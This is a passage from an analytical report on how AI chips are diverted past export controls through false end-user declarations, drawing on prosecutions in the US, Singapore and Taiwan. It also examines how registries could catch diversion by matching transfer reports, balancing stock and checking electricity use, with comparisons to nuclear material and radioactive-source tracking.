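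A live database lets a seller check a licence without a phone call, but only if it includes that licence. The NRC introduced its License Verification System in 2013. In 2022, GAO found that 30 of the 39 states that issue their own licences did not enter licences for category 3 material in the system that supplies data to the verification system. A seller who looked up a genuine category 3 licence from one of those states could have found no record. Sellers who often find no record may stop treating that as a warning.

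The database must also show what the licence allows, since an altered licence can carry a genuine licence number. Even then, a buyer with a limit of L can order L from each of two sellers and receive 2L, because each seller sees an order within the limit. To prevent this, the database needs a current figure for H, the amount the buyer already holds plus any orders on their way. The registry can then approve a new order q only if H + q ≤ L. NRC officials told GAO that radioactive materials licences were too complex for a fully automated check of this kind. The check might be easier for AI chips, because a registry would count whole items with serial numbers.

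### When the issuing official is corrupt

A corrupt official who will vouch for a certificate by telephone can also supply the specimen signature and enter the number in the database. Colonel Tidjani's certificate for UNITA would probably have passed every test in the table.

Officials can also disown genuine documents. When UN investigators showed Burkina Faso's government the certificates that Romanian companies had used, it called them forgeries, and the colonel named on them denied signing them. A forensic examination found them authentic. The investigators believed that someone had diverted the arms, though they had not established where they went. The colonel might well have vouched for the certificates if a Romanian official had telephoned him before the sale. A dated entry in a shared list would at least make it harder for an official to change his story later.

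An exporting country can also ask a second office to confirm the certificate, for example the foreign ministry when the defence ministry signed it. The trafficker then has to bribe people in both offices. This check slows honest sales, and it does not work if the government supports the scheme. The United Nations (2000) named Zaire under President Mobutu, Togo and Burkina Faso as having been willing to provide UNITA with certificates. In such cases the exporter needs evidence from outside the country, such as the destinations of the flights from Burgas.

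An honest official can cause the same problem by believing a false application. In GAO's 2016 test, the state official issued a real licence to a company that did not exist. Until GAO altered the licence, the state would have correctly told any seller who called that it was valid.

A chip registry would have less protection than an arms exporter who can check a certificate with a foreign ministry. The director who signs for the 1,000 servers works for the buyer, so a registrar who checks with the issuer is asking the company that wants the chips.

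## Genuine signatures on false statements in AI chip sales

In most of the AI chip cases that prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have brought, the buyer was a real company that allegedly lied about who would use the goods or where they would go. A supplier who checked the company register would have found the buyer listed.

A typical scheme has four steps.

1. A customer who cannot legally buy the chips agrees a price with a company that can, and sends it money.
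2. The company orders servers in its own name. It tells the supplier that it is the end user, or that the servers will stay in a permitted country.
3. The supplier delivers the servers and collects its payment.
4. The company sends the servers on, often through a third country and with papers that describe them as something else.

The company makes its false statement at step 2, but there may be little evidence that the statement is false until step 4. By then the supplier has been paid and has little reason to look.

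Most of what is publicly known about these schemes comes from charges that no court has tested. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 1 December 2026) reported that five US prosecutions had together produced guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence. It did not link every outcome to a particular case, so some cases may have progressed further than the announcements of charges suggest.

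### Three American buyers

Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, never took part in a property deal despite its name. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips for China. Fortune (2025), citing the indictment, reports that the defendants looked for Chinese customers and then placed orders through Janford and another US company.

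Prosecutors allege that 400 A100 chips reached China in two exports between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two more exports, one containing ten supercomputers with H100 chips and the other containing 50 H200 chips. The defendants allegedly routed goods through Malaysia and Thailand, falsified paperwork, wrote fake contracts and lied about the destination. They received more than $3.89 million from China and never applied for an export licence.

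The seller may not have been deceived by these lies. Brian Raymond, whose Alabama electronics company supplied chips to Janford, is one of the four people prosecutors charged in November 2025. If the allegations are true, Raymond already knew where the chips were going and would have learned nothing from checking his customer. The department did not say in its announcement how investigators first heard of Janford.

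In a Houston case, chip buyer Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million came from China to help pay for the scheme. The court was due to sentence Hsu on 18 February 2026.

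Prosecutors have charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in the Houston case. They allege that Gong's associates bought chips through straw purchasers (people who buy for someone else) and falsely indicated that the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at several US warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones that bore the name SANDKYAN, a company that does not exist. The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

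The seller and the customs service therefore received different false statements. The seller knew it was supplying Nvidia chips but didn't know who wanted them. A customs officer who opened a crate would have seen an unfamiliar brand that fitted the description on the papers. Yuan allegedly agreed to tell the people inspecting the relabelled chips not to mention China. He also allegedly discussed what story his company could tell to get back equipment that federal officers had detained.

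US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he and others gave US manufacturers false documents about the destination of servers worth more than $300 million, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. The servers allegedly went to Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, when sending them there did not require a US licence, and from there to China. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that the alleged buyers included the Chinese government.

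In one order, Lui allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100 chips, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy just over 1,000 servers, about the size of the sale to the buyer's director in the earlier example. Lui faces one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors have not said publicly what led them to him.

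All three companies were American. A seller in Alabama does not need an export licence to deliver to a buyer in Florida, so no licensing officer reviews the sale. The November 2026 rule that extended licensing to Malaysia also covers Indonesia, Brazil, and the other two Southeast Asian countries in the American cases, Singapore and Thailand. But EconoTimes reports that the rule exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States, so a front company in Tampa might still qualify for the exemption.

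### Statements to suppliers in Singapore

The Singapore charges are about what buyers told their suppliers. Prosecutors do not have to show that any server reached China.

The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) names three officers of the Aperia Group: Alan Wei, its chief executive, Jenny Lim, its finance chief, and Aaron Woon, its head of sales. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly told the server makers Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of the group's companies would be the end user. CNA's *More investigations needed for 3 men accused of fraud* reports that Wei and Woon also allegedly promised not to transfer the servers to anyone outside the authorised chain.

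A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them to other firms, and that he was one of its employees. Police say he controlled the company. In 2025 prosecutors put the amounts involved at about $250 million for Wei and Woon and $140 million for Li.

In November 2026 police charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with acquiring the proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud. Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026) reports that two companies he helped to run bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. If this is accurate, a company that had told its suppliers it would be the end user was reselling servers about once a week. Dell and Super Micro could not have seen this from Aperia's signature, but the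 sales would normally appear in the accounts of the seller and the buyers.

The minister for home affairs, K. Shanmugam, told reporters that an anonymous tip-off had started the investigation, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*. He said the tip-off had not come from another country. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, but he did not know whether they had stayed there. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* quotes him as saying, "We have no visibility beyond our borders."

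Even the contents of the servers are not fully established. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that the authorities believe the equipment may have contained Nvidia chips, but do not claim that every server did. In July 2026, lawyers for Wei and the Aperia companies said their clients would contest all the charges (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Shi and his two companies return to court on 4 January 2027.

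### A buyer that passed a site visit in Taiwan

The suppliers in the Taiwanese case required much more than a signature. To buy servers with Nvidia's B300 chips from Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary, a company had to get onto a list of Nvidia-approved buyers, file statements about the end user and end use, and promise not to resell. For orders of eight or more servers, staff from both suppliers also had to visit the site.

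Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, allege that a server trading company, Flying Tiger, met all these conditions with inside help. The fullest account of the indictment is *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. On 8 September 2025, Flying Tiger's general manager completed Super Micro's form, naming Flying Tiger as the end user and Taiwan as the country of installation. He wrote that the company would not export the servers to anyone under US sanctions, and that it had rented space in a Chief Telecom data centre.

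The visit took place two days later. Flying Tiger passed off a price quotation from Chief Telecom as a lease and hid the fact that the space was too small for 130 servers. A project manager at Chief Telecom had allegedly helped make the rental look real. Albatron, a distributor, placed the order and advanced the money, so Super Micro did not examine where Flying Tiger's funds came from.

Super Micro approved all 130 servers and delivered them in batches of 2, 64 and 64. According to prosecutors, they then went four ways.

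- Sixteen went straight to China in January 2026.
- Fifty went to Indonesia and on to China.
- Eight went to Japan, then Hong Kong, then China.
- Fifty-six never left Taiwan. Customs officers noticed something odd about the shipment, which was bound for Japan, and asked for a strategic goods export permit. The shipper applied for one with a false document that he had pasted together from Super Micro's web pages, and the scheme came to light before he received the permit.

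The pasted document was a forgery like the ones GAO used in its tests, but the shipper needed it only at the end. Flying Tiger had obtained the servers with a form that its own general manager filled out.

Prosecutors indicted the group on 24 August 2026. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts eight defendants, while CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* counts nine. CNA adds that breaking US chip controls is not a crime in Taiwan, so the main charges are breach of trust and forgery. UDN reports that the head of Albatron confessed and Flying Tiger's owner is a fugitive.

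The defendants include two Super Micro managers and an Nvidia manager, whom prosecutors call the core figure. Prosecutors say he hid Flying Tiger's lack of funds and the Chinese source of its payments. Nvidia disputes this, saying it investigated thoroughly and found no sign that its employee knew of any diversion, according to World Journal's *Nvidia員工涉轉賣高階伺服器*. Prosecutors stood by the charge, and a court has yet to rule on it.

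### Megaspeed

Two governments have investigated Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, but neither had announced charges against it by the end of November 2026.

The US Commerce Department began its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring systems detected signs of possible diversion, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department, as described by Business Today. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month.

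Singapore's police and customs service had opened their own investigation in February 2025. They were looking into whether servers that several companies had exported through Singapore to Malaysia had gone on to another country, contrary to the declarations. On 24 June 2025, BIS officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed, a visit to see whether exported goods were at their declared location. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that Singapore learned of the US interest in the company only through this check. The official statements do not give the result of the visit.

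Singapore's police interviewed the former chief executive, Alice Huang, on the same day. In February 2026 they found insufficient evidence that she had made inaccurate declarations about servers or committed related offences. They gave her a stern warning over separate inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

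To test the declarations, the police needed records from the countries where the servers' journeys began and ended, as well as evidence from Singapore. They asked the United States for help with Super Micro. The home affairs ministry complained in November 2026 that the company had given only "limited cooperation". Super Micro replied that it had engaged with every request, and denied that Megaspeed had ever been its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*.

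After the check, the US Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Exporters generally need a licence to supply a listed company. Officials can add a company without going to court, so the listing does not establish that Megaspeed broke the law.

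| Buyer | Declaration and recipient | Alleged route | What exposed it | Last reported legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | False destinations and fake contracts, to US authorities | Malaysia and Thailand to China | Not disclosed | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Hao Global, Houston | False goods and recipients, on shipping papers | China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Not disclosed | Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
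| Straw purchasers, Houston case | False customers, to sellers; "generic computer parts", on export papers | US warehouses to China and Hong Kong | Not disclosed; officers detained some goods | Gong and Yuan charged |
| Earthmade Computer, California | False destinations, to US manufacturers | Malaysia and Singapore to China | Not disclosed | Lui charged in October 2026 |
| Aperia Group and Luxuriate Your Life, Singapore | False end user or use, to Dell, Super Micro and Asus | Malaysia; final destination unknown | Anonymous tip-off | Five people and six companies charged, including later buyers; Wei and Aperia contest the charges |
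| Flying Tiger, Taiwan | False end user and site, to Super Micro | 74 servers to China, most through Indonesia | Customs query about a permit | Eight or nine people indicted in August 2026 |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | Possibly inaccurate declarations about servers, in Singapore | Malaysia; onward route under investigation | US monitoring systems | No charges; on the Entity List since November 2026 |

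When officials have explained how a case began, they have credited a tip-off, a customs query or a monitoring system, never a check on the signature or the company register.

### How much hardware is involved

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to say he had seen no evidence of AI chip smuggling. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* reports that the company has softened its tone as prosecutions have spread, while US officials allege that billions of dollars' worth of its hardware has reached China. Tavenner cites a higher estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025.

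Nvidia may see little diversion because it sells mainly to server makers and other established partners. Those firms sell to distributors or data centre operators, some of whom resell. A company can therefore know its first buyer well and have no record of the third buyer.

The price in the Lui case allows a rough comparison of the estimate with the prosecutions. If each of those servers held eight chips, each chip cost about $35,000, including its share of the server, and 450,000 of them would have cost nearly $16 billion. The charges against Lui, Hsu and the Janford defendants cover about $460 million. The US case against a Super Micro co-founder and two other men, who allegedly conspired to divert about $2.5 billion of equipment, brings the total to nearly $3 billion, just under a fifth of the chips' estimated cost.

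The missing four-fifths could be undetected smuggling, or the estimate could be too high. Criminal charges cover $3 billion of diverted hardware. The total would be $15 billion if prosecutors charge a fifth of the trade and $3.3 billion if they charge nine-tenths, but nobody can work out that share from the prosecutions alone.

The total also depends heavily on when someone adds it up. In January 2026 the main US cases came to less than $300 million, because prosecutors had not yet charged Lui or the Super Micro defendants. Lui's alleged shipments dated from 2023 and 2024. A low count of cases in one year is therefore weak evidence that little smuggling happened that year.

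Charges can also overstate the total, because they include attempted exports and goods that officers stopped, and some allegations may fail in court. The value of the servers in the Singapore case does not belong in the total, since officials have not established that the servers went to China.

People have also misread sales figures. Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, but goods shipped there made up less than 1 per cent of its revenue, according to Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*. The difference does not measure diversion, and neither do Nvidia's billings to customers headquartered in China.

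Counting the servers that a random sample of past buyers still had would be more informative than any of these numbers. Nvidia reportedly asked Dell and Super Micro in 2024 to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. Such an audit could yield an estimate of p if the auditors chose the customers at random and published the results.

### What a supplier could have noticed

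The usual remedy for false declarations is the know-your-customer check, in which a seller finds out who the buyer is, who owns it, how it will pay and what it will do with the goods. Some buyers in these cases showed warning signs before the sale.

Data centre chips are an odd order for an estate agency, and a seller who asked Janford about its property business would have found that it had none. FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that Ho tried to change the company's name to "Janford AI Solutions Realty" in May 2025. By then, the two completed exports had allegedly taken place.

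A company's founding date can also look suspicious. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes charges against two people over chips worth tens of millions of dollars. Pakistan Today's *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips* reports that their California company, ALX Solutions, was founded in 2022, shortly after the United States imposed its chip controls. But honest entrepreneurs also started AI companies around then.

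Luxuriate Your Life would have passed the same test. Its name doesn't suggest a server company, but AsiaOne's *Alleged fraud involving Nvidia chips* found that it had been in the Singapore register since January 2021, well before the controls. Its website advertised network equipment and data centres.

The warning signs were clearest at Flying Tiger, a server trader that declared itself the end user of 130 servers. It had a quotation instead of a lease, and a distributor was providing the money. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports that the site lacked the racks, power and bandwidth for the order. A visitor with a list of what 130 servers need could have found this out in an afternoon.

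Other evidence became available only to investigators. The supplier sees a payment from a local company, even when a bank might see the money arrive from China. Aperia's alleged resales were recorded in its own books. The Keelung defendants had allegedly arranged in early 2025 to control a company in Japan and use it as a staging post, and Super Micro had no obvious way to learn of it.

Warning signs are also common among honest buyers. Suppose that 20 of a supplier's 1,000 new customers are fronts, and that a check flags 12 of them along with 98 of the 980 honest customers. Only 12 of the 110 flagged customers, about 11 per cent, are fronts, and the check misses the other eight. A supplier that turns away every flagged customer loses 98 honest ones, so its sales staff have a reason to accept a plausible explanation.

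The staff may also have a personal reason. Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人* (2026) reports that the two Super Micro managers in Taiwan allegedly earned bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000 from the Flying Tiger orders. One had explained the review process to the buyer in advance. The other worked out that the servers were going to China and allegedly took a share of the profits instead of reporting it.

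A supplier could reduce this risk by giving the decision to reviewers who earn nothing from the sale. The reviewers could request the lease from the data centre's accounts department instead of its project manager, who might be involved in the scheme. They could also trace the payment back past the distributor.

Even they might not have found the Chinese customers in September 2025. According to UDN's account of the indictment, Flying Tiger intended to sell to a different buyer when it signed. That buyer could not pay after the first two servers arrived, and the head of Albatron only then helped Flying Tiger find customers in China. Super Micro would have had to ask again after delivery to learn who those customers were.

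## Matching both parties' records and balancing the stock

The seller and the buyer of a server each keep a record of the sale, so a registry can ask both for a report and compare the two. This is an example of reconciliation, which means comparing independent records of the same transfers and stocks to find where they disagree. A buyer who lies about a delivery then has to make the lie match records that other people keep.

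### Matching two reports of one transfer

For the sale of 1,000 servers, the registrar could proceed as follows.

1. The seller reports the serial number of every server it ships, along with the buyer's name, the delivery address, the shipping date and the expected date of arrival.
2. The buyer's staff unpack the servers and report which ones arrived, when, and from whom. They should scan the labels on the machines, because copying the list that the director signed would prove nothing.
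3. The registry's software pairs the two reports by serial number and checks that each party named the other.
4. The software closes every pair that agrees and sends the rest to the registrar's staff.

Suppose the seller reports 1,000 servers, the buyer reports 990, and 985 serial numbers match. Fifteen numbers on the seller's list and five on the buyer's are left unmatched. If a clerk mistyped the buyer's five, they account for five of the seller's fifteen, and ten servers are still missing. Comparing only the totals would also have shown a gap of ten, but not which servers were missing. If ten other servers had arrived in their place, the totals would have matched.

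| Mismatch | Innocent cause | Worrying cause | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent but not received | The shipment is slow, or the buyer forgot to report | Someone diverted the server on the way | Ask the carrier for proof of delivery |
| Received but not sent | Someone mistyped a number, or the buyer reported first | The server came from an undeclared seller | Ask the named seller to search its dispatch records |
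| Two holders report the same serial number | A clerk copied the wrong line | Someone put a genuine number on another machine | Examine both machines |
| Late report | The person who files reports was away | The holder wants time to move the goods | Look for a pattern in the holder's earlier reports |

### Balancing the stock

A buyer can report every delivery correctly and sell the servers a month later without telling anyone. The two delivery reports will still match, so the registrar also has to check what the buyer should have left. The inventory difference, D, is the number of items the books say should be present minus the number found:

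D = O + R − S − L − C

Here O is the opening stock, R is receipts, S is shipments to other holders, L is recorded losses and C is the counted closing stock.

Suppose the buyer began the year with 200 servers, received the 1,000, shipped 150 to other registered holders and reported that a fire had destroyed 10. According to the books, 200 + 1,000 − 150 − 10 = 1,040 servers should remain. If the count is 940, then 100 are missing, worth about $40 million at $400,000 each.

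The number of servers can match the registry even after a theft, if the buyer replaces 100 missing servers with 100 old ones that were never registered. The registrar therefore has to compare the serial numbers in the books with those on the machines. Listing the chips inside each server also helps, since a buyer could sell the chips and keep the cases.

The result also depends on who supplies each figure. If the Pennsylvania pharmacist left deliveries out of his inventory, as alleged, R was too low by the number of tablets he took home, and his own books could have balanced. Using the distributor's figure for R would have revealed the missing tablets in D.

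A chip registrar could likewise use the sellers' records for what a holder received and the next buyers' records for what it shipped. Recorded losses are harder to confirm, because a holder can write off servers as stolen or scrapped. A police report or a recycler's receipt would help, although a smuggler might arrange those too.

For items that people count one by one, D should be zero. Any other result means someone made a mistake, or an item is missing or unrecorded. Nuclear plants cannot expect zero because their staff have to weigh and sample powders and liquids. Every measurement has a small error, and some material stays behind in pipes and filters. The *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, calls this difference "material unaccounted for".

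In a large plant, measurement errors can be bigger than the amount of plutonium a thief would need for a bomb. Suppose a plant receives 8,000 kg of plutonium in a year, ships the same amount, and measures each total with a standard error of 0.1 per cent, or 8 kg. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(8² + 8²), or about 11 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. An inspector could not tell a loss of that size from measurement error, whereas one missing server in 1,040 should stand out.

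### Tracking radioactive sources

The NRC has matched reports in this way since it opened its National Source Tracking System in December 2008. The system covers sealed sources, capsules of radioactive material. A rule in the Federal Register (2006) required manufacturers to give each tracked source a unique serial number.

The current rule, eCFR's *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources*, requires the sender and receiver to each report a transfer by the end of the next business day. The sender includes an estimated arrival date, so officials know when to expect the second report. Licence holders must correct an error within five business days of finding it. Every January they must compare their stock with the system's records and resolve any differences.

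Early results were poor. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Deployment of the National Source Tracking System* (2010) examined a December 2009 report in which 106 of 560 transfers (19 per cent) had been without a receipt for at least six months. In April 2010, 242 of 1,276 shipments (also 19 per cent) were at least 30 days overdue. NRC staff told the auditors that nobody had reported a tracked source lost or missing during the audit.

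Most of the unmatched transfers were therefore probably paperwork failures. Many licence holders faxed their reports to a contractor, who typed them in. The contractor handled about 70 per cent of transactions in December 2009. Some faxes arrived blank or illegible, and the senders received no acknowledgement that would have revealed the problem. Staff also recorded shipments that had never happened.

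The software produced some duplicates. A receiver that reported first had to create a placeholder for the sender's shipment, and the sender's report then appeared as a second shipment. A chip registry could avoid this by keeping an early receipt open until the seller reports.

At the same error rate, a chip registry would have about 190 open cases for every 1,000 servers. A smuggler who diverted ten servers could hope that the registry would mistake the missing records for reporting errors, such as lost faxes. Electronic reporting should help. In a 2026 statement, the NRC said that about 1 per cent of responses were faxed or posted forms, while 73 per cent came through the online system or as computer files. There seems to be no recent public figure for overdue receipts, so it is unclear how much the matching has improved.

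Reporting to the system takes little time. About 977 licence holders spend a total of 2,181 hours a year on it, or a little over two hours each. The NRC spends about $3.4 million on the system.

Canada requires some reports before a sealed source moves, which gives officials a chance to intervene. According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *National Sealed Source Registry and Sealed Source Tracking System Annual Report 2025* (2026), holders must report a domestic transfer 24 hours ahead and an export seven days ahead. The receiver then has two days to report the arrival.

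Canadian inspectors also compare the records with the sources in stock. They checked tracking in 72 inspections in 2025 and found 66 holders compliant. Four of the six failures concerned reporting periods, one was for improper tracking of movements, and one was for incomplete records. The 8 per cent failure rate is not comparable with the American 19 per cent, because the Canadian figure is a share of inspections and the American figure is a share of transfers.

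For the yearly check in the United States, the NRC asks licence holders to correct their own lists of sources and then confirm them online. This should catch honest mistakes, but a holder who has sold a source illegally can falsely confirm that it is still there.

Both countries require reports of every movement only for categories 1 and 2. GAO recommended that the NRC add category 3, the kind of material GAO's investigators bought with forged licences.

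The tracking system also depends on accurate licence records because it receives data from the NRC's licensing database. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Web-Based Licensing System* (2025) found that the database's licensing and inspection modules lacked quality data. If a licence record is wrong, both parties' reports can match even though the recipient should not have the source.

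### Nuclear material and medicines

In the US, the sender and receiver of nuclear material also each report the transfer. According to the eCFR, the sender must report by the end of the next working day and the receiver within ten days. But the supplier of an import is abroad, so the rules require anyone who imports a kilogram or more of uranium or thorium source material to fill in the supplier's half of the form as well as their own. The two halves will therefore agree no matter what the importer writes. Importers of spent fuel for storage must also verify the fuel's identity, which is a better safeguard than having the importer complete both halves.

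An independent check on an import requires the exporting country's record. The IAEA makes this check for nuclear material through what it calls transit matching. Kimberly Gilligan of Oak Ridge National Laboratory explains in her summary of a 2013 study that most states must declare their shipments and receipts within set times, while the nuclear-weapon states do so voluntarily.

The IAEA has received reports of about 900,000 nuclear transactions a year, about 500,000 of them transfers. Its software could automatically match about 95 per cent of transfers within a country but only about 25 per cent of those between countries. Cross-border matches can fail because the two countries may report on different dates or divide the same shipment into different batches. Each chip has a serial number, so chips should be easier to match across borders if both countries collect it.

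For medicines, US officials routinely receive only the supplier's record of a transfer. Distributors report sales of the most tightly controlled drugs to the DEA at least every three months, while pharmacies keep their receipts and stock counts on their own premises. The DEA can see from these reports that a pharmacy is buying an unusual amount, but its investigators also need the pharmacy's records to learn whether the tablets reached patients.

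| System | Sender's report | Receiver's report | Check on stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| US radioactive sources | Next business day | Next business day | Holder confirms its list every January |
| Canadian radioactive sources | 24 hours before a domestic transfer, 7 days before an export | Within 2 days | Inspectors compare records with sources |
| US nuclear material | Next working day | Within 10 days | Holder measures its stock and balances the books |
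| US controlled medicines | At least every three months | No routine report; pharmacy keeps records | Pharmacy counts at least every two years |

### Records from a third party

If the seller and the buyer are working together, their reports will match. Both can enter the same 1,000 serial numbers and the same delivery date while a lorry takes the goods to an airport instead. The registry may even look more accurate than usual, since people who prepare their reports together make fewer typing errors. In the Florida case, the seller was allegedly part of the scheme.

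The registrar then needs a record from somebody who does not profit from the lie.

- The chip maker knows which chips it made and which server manufacturer or distributor bought them. Its list would expose an invented serial number, and would give the registry a starting total. It may not know who owns a chip after two or three resales.
- Customs officers in the exporting and importing countries each record a shipment. A server that left one country but never entered the other is worth a telephone call. This comparison fails if the export papers misdescribe the goods, as they allegedly did in the Houston case.
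- Repair workshops see chips long after the sale. If a chip that should be in Malaysia arrives for repair from another country, the registrar has a reason to ask the registered holder about it. A smuggler can avoid the workshop by repairing the chip privately or throwing it away.
- The electricity company measures how much power a site uses, and has no need to know what the buyer promised. Its readings can show whether a site uses enough power for the declared servers, but not which servers are there.

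Even these parties may have something to gain, since a chip maker earns money from the sale and a smuggler can bribe a customs officer. But the smuggler has to deceive or recruit more people each time the registrar adds an independent record. Some chips could also report automatically, without relying on the holder's staff.

### What electricity use can reveal

An eight-chip server needs about 10 kilowatts (kW) when it is working hard. For the sale in the example:

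1,000 servers × 10 kW = 10,000 kW = 10 megawatts (MW)

If the data centre has only a 2 MW connection, it cannot run all the servers at full load. If it has a 10 MW connection but the meter rarely reads above 1 MW, most of the servers are either idle or somewhere else.

Working backwards from the meter to a number of servers is much less precise. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that Nvidia rates its H100 and H200 chips at 700 watts and its B200 at 1,000 watts, and that chips do not necessarily use their rated power. Other parts of the server and the cooling system also need electricity. The estimate is

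N = P ÷ (s × u × e)

where P is the site's average power, s is the full load of one server, u is the fraction of that load in use and e is the ratio of the site's total power to the power that reaches the computers.

Suppose the meter shows 10 MW. With 10 kW servers at half load and an overhead ratio of 1.1, the site has about 1,800 servers. With 14 kW servers at full load and a ratio of 1.5, it has about 480. These values are assumed, and a registrar who knew the server model could narrow the range. Even so, the meter is unlikely to reveal the 100 missing servers in the stock balance, though it is much better at revealing a nearly empty building.

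A buyer may store servers for months before the building is ready, so the registrar can ask for an installation date and check the electricity meter after that date. A dishonest buyer could still run old computers to use up the electricity, at some expense.

### OBON's missing data centre

US officials have applied the same reasoning to OBON, a Bangkok company. In the US case against a Super Micro co-founder, the accused allegedly used OBON as the declared buyer for about $2.5 billion of servers that went to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says officials believe Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 MW of data centre space it would have needed for the servers. These are still allegations, and nobody has accused Nvidia of helping smugglers.

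The 100 MW figure is plausible. At $400,000 a server, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 servers, which would need 62.5 MW at 10 kW each. More powerful servers and cooling could bring the total close to 100 MW.

Mondaq's *Thailand Data Center Entry Kit* puts the live capacity of all Thai data centres at about 350 MW in 2024. A new customer that needed 100 MW, a large share of that total, would have been hard to overlook, and a supplier could have asked which building it meant to use.

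Nvidia rejected the criticism. A spokesperson called a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". The company argues that start-ups can use servers as security to raise money for other things, including data centre space. A buyer might therefore order servers in good faith before finding a building for them.

The Thai figures give some support for this. The country's investment board approved at least 38 data centre projects in 2025, totalling about 2,066 MW, an average of 54 MW each. Many companies in Thailand evidently had large plans but no working building. A buyer's lack of space on the day of the order is therefore weak evidence of smuggling.

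It is stronger evidence on the day of delivery, because $2.5 billion of servers earn nothing in a warehouse and lose value as newer models appear. A supplier could accept the order but release each batch of servers only after the buyer shows a signed lease and a power connection for it. This would let a genuine start-up grow, though it would delay the supplier's revenue.

Officials can also look for electricity use at the suspected destination. Bloomberg reported that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. In eight-chip servers, the chips would need roughly 144 MW. New buildings and power lines of that size are hard to hide, but they show only that the operators expected to get chips, not who supplied them.

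### Singapore's share of Nvidia's sales

Comparisons of national figures can mislead when the figures measure different things, as with the gap between Nvidia's billings to Singapore and its shipments there. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a compilation of news reports, similarly says, based on 2025 statistics, that Singapore accounts for 22 per cent of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales but only 1 per cent of the chips in use.

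Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November 2026 that the vast majority of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, because suppliers send them straight to their final destinations. His explanation is reasonable, since companies often pay from a regional head office.

But the explanation does not show where the other chips went. Wong said the government knows exactly how data centres in Singapore deploy their chips and can help US officials to check. Singapore customs would have no import record for a server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to another country. The servers in the Singapore fraud case did pass through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, so direct shipment cannot account for every sale.

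A registry could settle much of this by recording the billing address, the delivery address and the place of installation separately. The registrar could then try to match every sale billed to Singapore to an import in the country of delivery. Some of those import records would have to come from Malaysia, whose trade minister has said his government does not know who is importing the chips.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

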